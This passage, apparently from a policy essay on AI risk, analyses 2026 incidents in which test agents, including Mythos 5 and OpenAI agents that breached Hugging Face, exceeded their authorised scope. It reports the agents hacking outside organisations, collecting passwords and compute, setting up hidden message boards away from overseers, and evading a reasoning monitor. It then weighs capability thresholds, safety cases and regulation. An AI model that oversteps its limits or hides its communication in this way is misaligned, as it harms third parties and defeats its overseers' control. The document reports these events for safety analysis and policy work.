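| Mythos 5 publishes a malicious package | No | Directed | Probably not, because the plan was long and often went wrong | No |
| Anthropic's research model breaks into a company | No | Directed until it stopped | Possibly, as the techniques were basic | No |
| Agents go beyond AISI's test | Not to this extent | Mostly one sustained effort by one agent | Unlikely for the worst case | No |

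Whether the agents' behaviour was unexpected depends on whose expectations count. An OpenAI team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet in late May, about six weeks before the breach. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs. The people in charge of responding to an outage in early July did not know what the message board meant. OpenAI's technical report on the incident still lists the May communication as unexpected.

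This is discouraging for people who hope that early failures will warn everyone in time. Some employees noticed the warnings, but the warnings did not reach the people who could have stopped the tests. OpenAI did respond to the breach itself, locking away the research model and delaying some of its training. In September, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* reported that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI had every reason to expect that kind of behaviour after July, but this did not make the model safe to release.

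There is good evidence that the behaviour was directed. When OpenAI rebuilt the service that agents had used for their messages, the rebuild erased their message board. New agents found another way to communicate within about a day of the tests restarting. AISI saw something similar when one agent publicly offered to work with others and later agents reused the accounts it had left behind. If different agents keep reaching the same result in different ways, they have an aim in the thin sense.

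While trying to pass a test, OpenAI's agents collected passwords, computing power and control over other systems, much as Omohundro and Bostrom predicted for agents with almost any goal. They showed less interest in self-preservation. Many volunteered for experiments likely to end their own runs, although some of these agents thought they had already failed and had little to lose.

Capability mattered most in the Hugging Face attack, where agents had to find several unknown flaws and combine them. But capability does not explain which capable models misbehave. In Anthropic's simulated copy of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. At OpenAI, the newer model misbehaved more often. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026)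 reports that Astra slipped malicious code into software outside its task in 29.2% of simulated runs, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%. A more capable model can therefore be less or more likely to exceed its instructions.

Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. However, people had told all these agents to attack something. The agents chose the wrong victims, but they did not come up with the idea of hacking.

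### What each view can claim

The incidents support the worry about opacity in one important way. Anthropic had Mythos 5's complete written reasoning but at first still misjudged why the model had acted. One of Anthropic's newer monitoring programs, which checks a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness, would have missed the incident because it classified the targets as simulated based on that reasoning. Anthropic searched the training data and found no single cause.

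At OpenAI, however, the agents' reasoning was often blunt. OpenAI says the monitoring system it was using by late August would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. That system may have benefited from hindsight, but in July OpenAI was not running its monitors on these tests, so the problem was more a lack of monitoring than difficulty understanding the agents.

The attack on Hugging Face rested on a mistake about the scorer, and the Claude models misjudged whether their surroundings were real. People who worry about unreliable systems can cite both mistakes. But Mythos 5's mistakes mostly gave it a reason to continue, whereas ordinary mistakes should sometimes have made it too cautious. When Anthropic showed the same evidence to separate copies of the model without the history of the attack, they were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. The model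 could read the evidence correctly when it had no task to finish. This looks like statistical bias, and a majority vote among several copies in the middle of the attack would not have fixed it.

The Hugging Face incident is the best real-world evidence so far for the view that capable systems may escape control. For 11 days after the board reappeared, OpenAI did not realise what its agents were doing. This was probably a loss of control under the UN panel's broad definition, but not under Bengio and colleagues' stricter one, because Hugging Face and OpenAI regained control within days of noticing.

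The agents also fell well short of the relentless planner in the classic argument. They obstructed one another, some refused to take part, and they spent enormous effort on a score they could already have had. In a later test, OpenAI found that its models were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. A fixed drive for power should not depend so much on the setting. The evidence fits Amodei's middle position better, because the behaviour was coherent and destructive in some conditions and rare in others.

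The incidents give the least direct support to concerns about misuse, since no human attacker was involved. They do show what an attacker could ask an AI to do. In the 2025 espionage campaign, people had to choose the targets and approve the important steps, whereas OpenAI's agents did both themselves.

### Whether the tests were to blame

A rival explanation is that these were ordinary security failures. Anthropic believes none of its incidents would have happened if the tests had been isolated from the internet as planned. OpenAI and AISI had both switched off safeguards that ordinary customers get. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that AISI had not explicitly told its agents what they must not do online. Many agents also had an impossible task and no good way to give up. The early version of Opus 4.6 broke into other organisations' systems after being unable to abandon its task.

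These points are true, and they should make people careful about applying the results to a chatbot on someone's phone. But access that was left open explains only how an agent could reach a victim, not why Mythos 5 attacked so much more often than other models in the same situation. AISI also found that some agents went beyond the test even when they had everything they needed to solve it properly. OpenAI's agents had no such access and got out through flaws that neither OpenAI nor the software's maker knew about.

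Both explanations can be right, because each incident required a security gap and a model that would exploit it. Better security would have prevented most of the harm, and so would a model that stopped when it reached a stranger's computer. Companies have tried for decades to eliminate security gaps without success, which is a good reason not to rely on better security alone.

Pinsent Masons also reports that some commentators suspected a publicity stunt to show off powerful products. This is hard to reconcile with the fact that Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement before OpenAI came forward.

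### How much the known cases can tell us

These are only the cases that somebody detected and published, and nearly all of them come from tests of hacking ability, so we cannot tell from them how often agents exceed their instructions in everyday work. Even within the tests, the danger was concentrated in a few unusual situations, so an average can mislead. Anthropic's first search found six bad runs in 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500, but Mythos 5 did serious harm in roughly four out of five simulated runs that copied the conditions of its incident. Anthropic says it had never tested that combination of conditions before release.

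METR (2026) said in August that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking outsiders. But some incidents probably remain undiscovered, since the two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact in July had not noticed that Claude had broken in. Kumari also lists an incident involving Meta's Muse Spark model among those that exposed weak testing environments and access controls, so the problem is not confined to two developers.

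The known cases are even weaker evidence of how common misuse is. Developers can search the records of their tests, but a criminal who runs an open-weight model on his own computer does not publish his records. Suppose, hypothetically, that 100 accidents and 1,000 cases of misuse happen in a year, and that people discover 90% of the accidents but only 5% of the misuse. The public would hear of 90 accidents and 50 cases of misuse, and might conclude that accidents were nearly twice as common as misuse when they were actually a tenth as common.

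## What each view would have developers and governments do

Developers and governments have to choose precautions without knowing how common accidents and misuse are, so their choices depend partly on which danger they expect. They would face such a choice if, for example, an electricity company wanted an AI agent to plan repairs and switch parts of its network on and off.

An adviser who worries about opacity would ask interpretability researchers to look for faults inside the model, and would limit the agent to work an engineer can check. One who worries about unreliability would test the agent many times on each kind of task, with both good and hurried instructions, and with both working and broken tools. She would also want it to hand the job to an engineer whenever its confidence is low. She might let it plan repairs now but bar it from operating the switches for another year.

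An adviser who fears loss of control would worry that a misaligned agent could behave well until it had access to the switches, so a low error rate would not satisfy him. He would want research into the aims that training produces, constant monitoring, and a shutdown mechanism the agent cannot block. He might also want developers to stop building more capable models until this research catches up. An adviser who worries about misuse would ask who can give the agent orders. She would restrict logins, have the model refuse dangerous commands, protect it from theft, and keep manual controls at the substations in case an attacker took over the software.

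The company could do most of this at once, and some precautions make sense under every view. Keeping the agent off the open internet, for example, limits the damage from a mistake, an escape or a stolen password. The dispute matters when the company can't afford every precaution, or when one precaution undermines another. It also matters to anyone who writes rules, because they have to choose what to measure, and most current rules rely on capability.

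### How a capability threshold works

To set a capability threshold, a developer picks a severe harm, such as a cyberattack on a power grid, and describes an ability that would make that harm much easier to cause. It then tests new models for that ability. If a model has it, the developer applies stronger safeguards, which it should have chosen beforehand. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as companies with policies of this kind.

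Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model at the "High" level needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model at the "Critical" level also needs them during development. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. It still released Astra, but the public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the model's full hacking abilities.

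Developers set separate thresholds for different dangers. Anthropic, for instance, assesses how much a model could help with chemical and biological weapons separately from how well it can do AI research. Separate thresholds make sense because the dangers need different safeguards. A classifier that blocks answers about viruses would not stop a model from sabotaging its developer's research.

### What the law requires

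The European Union's AI Act uses computing power as a stand-in for capability. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Regulators can apply this test before anyone has measured what the model can do, but it becomes less reliable as developers learn to build more capable models with the same computing power.

Developers of such models must test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Companies that sign a code of practice agree to estimate and model the risks with "state of the art" methods. Jackson, Raman and colleagues point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) that the code does not define these methods and that there is no consensus on what they are.

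California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. As Jackson and colleagues summarise it, developers must assess catastrophic risks, meaning those that could plausibly contribute to an event causing more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. They must also publish their assessments and precautions. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires large developers to disclose safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents.

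Computing power largely determines which models these rules cover, but the duties they impose concern harm, and incident reports describe what systems have actually done. However, the laws mostly let developers choose the method of assessment, so developers can comply using the capability thresholds they already have.

The focus on large events also leaves out harm that accumulates through small ones. If a chatbot gave 1,000 people fatally wrong drug doses over a year, one at a time, no single event would come near 50 deaths.

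### The case for capability thresholds

A developer can measure a dangerous ability before it does harm, often with few tests. AISI needed only ten attempts to find that Claude Mythos Preview could complete a 32-step attack on a simulated network. By contrast, showing that a model misbehaves less than once in 100,000 tasks takes about 300,000 tests with no misbehaviour.

Ability also limits how much harm some failures can do. An agent that can't find flaws in a bank's software can't use them to break into the bank, whether it has bad aims, misunderstands its instructions or works for a criminal. People who disagree about the source of the danger can therefore agree on a level of ability at which to add safeguards.

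That limit applies only to harm that requires skill. A simple program could black out a city by mistake if the electricity company gave it control of the switches. In that case the possible damage depends on the program's access, which a capability test does not measure.

A high score is also better evidence than a low one, since a model may be able to do more than it shows in a test. Thresholds are therefore more useful for deciding when to add safeguards than when it is safe to remove them.

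### The case against relying on them

Jackson and colleagues describe capabilities as sources of risk rather than risks in themselves. A test can show that a model is able to do something dangerous, but not how likely or serious the harm would be. Drawing on a workshop with 22 experts, they call for a move from capability-centred evaluation to risk models that connect a system's abilities, and the setting in which people use it, to actual harm.

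The incidents of 2026 support them. In replays of the same incident, newer Claude models did serious harm much less often than Mythos 5, and OpenAI's models were far less likely to attack infrastructure when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions. A capability score would not have revealed either difference. If two models are equally good at hacking, but one exceeds its instructions in 1 job in 100 and the other in 1 in 100,000, the first is a thousand times more likely to cause an incident on a given job. A threshold for hacking ability would still put both in the same category.

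Thresholds can also be vague about who is using the model. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), by some of the same researchers, notes that companies often don't say whether they mean a novice or an expert attacker. If a model raised a novice's chance of success from zero to 1% and an expert's from 20% to 40%, a company that tested it only with novices might conclude that it was nearly harmless.

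The same researchers criticise companies for comparing new models with existing AI systems instead of with what people can do without AI. This comparison can make each small increase in risk seem acceptable.

Even a well-defined threshold helps only if its safeguards are strong enough. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company's policy a score of 25% for how well it showed that its safeguards would keep risk tolerable. The policy linked greater capability to stronger safeguards but did not fully explain why those safeguards would be enough.

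### Risk models and safety cases

Jackson and colleagues would still use capability tests, but as one input to a risk calculation. A modeller describes how an attack or accident would unfold, then estimates the probability of each step and the resulting damage. Suppose 50 criminal groups each attempt four attacks a year, 10% of the attacks succeed, and each success causes $2 million of damage. The expected damage is $40 million a year. If AI doubles the number of groups, doubles the attacks each one attempts and raises the success rate to 15%, the expected damage rises sixfold to $240 million, although no single factor has more than doubled.

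A company can also use the calculation to choose precautions, for example by comparing what it would save by banning criminal accounts with what it would save by training the model to refuse.

However, these models can be badly wrong. Most assume that the steps of an attack are independent, which Jackson and colleagues say is rarely justified, because an AI system that is good at one step is likely to be good at the others. Suppose an attack has three steps and half of all AI systems can do each one. If the abilities are unrelated, only one system in eight can do all three (0.5³). If the same systems can do every step, half can do all three, and assuming independence makes the danger look a quarter of its actual size.

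Nobody can check forecasts of AI catastrophes against a record of past ones, the way insurers check flood forecasts. Risk models also cover only some of the ways things could go wrong, so they may give only a lower bound on the danger. Jackson and colleagues, several of whom develop such models, acknowledge both problems and suggest using multiple models with different assumptions. If the models disagree about the total damage but agree about which safeguard would prevent most of it, a company has a good reason to start with that safeguard.

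A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The electricity company might argue that its agent will not cut off a hospital because the agent has no access to the hospital's supply line and an engineer must approve any change to nearby lines. It would have to show that the access controls work and that engineers don't approve every request automatically. Unlike a threshold, a safety case covers the agent's ability, behaviour and setting together.

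A safety case can leave out a danger its writer did not think of, and it does not by itself estimate how likely a failure is. Jackson and colleagues suggest that risk models could supply some of the missing evidence. The developer has an interest in a favourable conclusion, so someone independent should try to refute the safety case. Workshop participants thought that an organisation should not audit a developer to which it also sells services.

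In September 2026 OpenAI proposed that developers prepare safety cases before frontier training runs, which produce the most advanced models. A check before release would not have stopped most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because they were copies of a model OpenAI never intended to release. But before training there is no finished model to test, and developers can predict a model's average performance better than its particular skills. An early safety case should therefore probably rely mainly on containment, monitoring and clear conditions for stopping the run.

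### How 272 experts ranked the risks

Developers and governments also need to decide which risks deserve the most effort. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 specialists from 37 countries about 24 risks. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. 214 people completed all three rounds, which ran between September and November 2025.

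For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses. These were the five most severe risks if organisations and governments took no further precautions specific to AI:

| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe within five years |
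|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% |

"Lack of capability or robustness" and "lack of transparency" both fell outside the top five. The categories match the two views too loosely for this to settle the dispute in favour of people who fear capability. Saeri and colleagues defined dangerous capabilities to include harm from malicious people, misaligned systems and plain failures, so an expert could rate that risk highly for any of these reasons. Weapons and cyberattacks are clearly misuse, but false information, whose severity score is only 0.05 below the highest, covers systems that mislead people inadvertently, which is what people who worry about unreliability fear.

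The question may also have led the experts to underrate a lack of transparency, which does much of its harm by making other problems harder to find. Someone who asked how much damage broken smoke alarms cause by themselves might similarly conclude that they hardly matter. The result is not due to a shortage of specialists, since 163 of the experts claimed expertise in transparency, more than for any other risk.

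In a separate question, all respondents were asked to choose the three risks that most concerned them. Weapons and cyberattacks ranked first, but only 26.8% chose them. Overreliance on AI and its unsafe use ranked eighth on this question, compared with twentieth by severity.

The survey's probabilities may be too high. Specialists often give extreme outcomes a higher chance than people with good forecasting records do, and people who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues. Different groups of experts also rated different risks, which makes small gaps in the ranking hard to interpret. The figures should not be added together because the categories overlap, as MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) notes. The survey also ended before the incidents of 2026.

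Experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues thought that practical, affordable precautions by companies and governments would considerably reduce the risk of catastrophe. With such precautions, they put the chance of catastrophe at 12% for dangerous capabilities, at 12% for weapons and cyberattacks, and at 9% for misalignment, down from about 17%. But the survey did not specify the precautions, so each expert may have imagined different ones.

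They also did not ask which precautions would work best, and the most severe risk is not always the best place to spend money. If the same budget could cut either a $100 billion risk by 1% or a $40 billion risk by 5%, spending it on the smaller risk would prevent twice as much harm.

The experts gave developers and governments most of the responsibility for reducing the risks, although users and the public are most exposed to them. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* argues that voluntary action by developers will not be enough, because a company that slows down for safety puts itself at a disadvantage while everyone shares the benefit. Anthropic's policy illustrates the problem. Time reported that in February 2026 the company dropped its pledge to pause development when it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over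 its competitors.

### Where the remedies conflict

More reliable systems cause fewer accidents but are also more useful to attackers, so the dispute about which danger is greater affects what a developer should do. Suppose accidents with a model cost $400 million a year and misuse costs $100 million, and that an improvement in reliability would halve the cost of accidents but raise the cost of misuse by half. The total would fall from $500 million to $350 million. If misuse cost $400 million and accidents $100 million, the same improvement would raise the total to $650 million.

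A developer can reduce this conflict by choosing which kinds of reliability to improve. For example, making an agent check with its user before it deletes anything protects careless customers but gives criminals little help. The developer could also limit the most dependable version to customers whose identity it has verified.

Releasing a model's weights creates a similar conflict. Outside researchers can examine the model's internals and check the developer's claims, but the developer can no longer monitor or ban users. If the model has no dangerous abilities, the scrutiny is probably worth the lost control. A capability threshold is most useful for models that could help someone make a biological weapon, because releasing one would be a mistake that couldn't be undone.

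Developers could instead let selected researchers study a model's internals without releasing it, though whoever selects the researchers can leave out the harshest critics. The workshop participants favoured a similar compromise for risk models, with general findings made public and detailed attack scenarios restricted to trusted bodies.

Even people who worry about misuse can disagree about restricting access. Those who mainly fear terrorists may want only a few governments and companies to have the most capable models, while those who mainly fear dictators will see this as giving dictators a monopoly. The Delphi panel considered concentration of power nearly as severe a risk as weapons and cyberattacks.

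Better control over AI systems has a related drawback. A system that always obeys its owner is less likely to escape human control, but it will carry out cruel orders. A system that refused such orders would protect people from its owner, but they would have to trust its judgement about which orders to refuse.

A developer can partly avoid this choice by separating refusal from resistance. A model could decline to draw up a list of dissidents and still let its owner switch it off or retrain it. That would protect people from a model with bad judgement, but not for long from a determined owner, who could retrain the model until it agreed to write the list.
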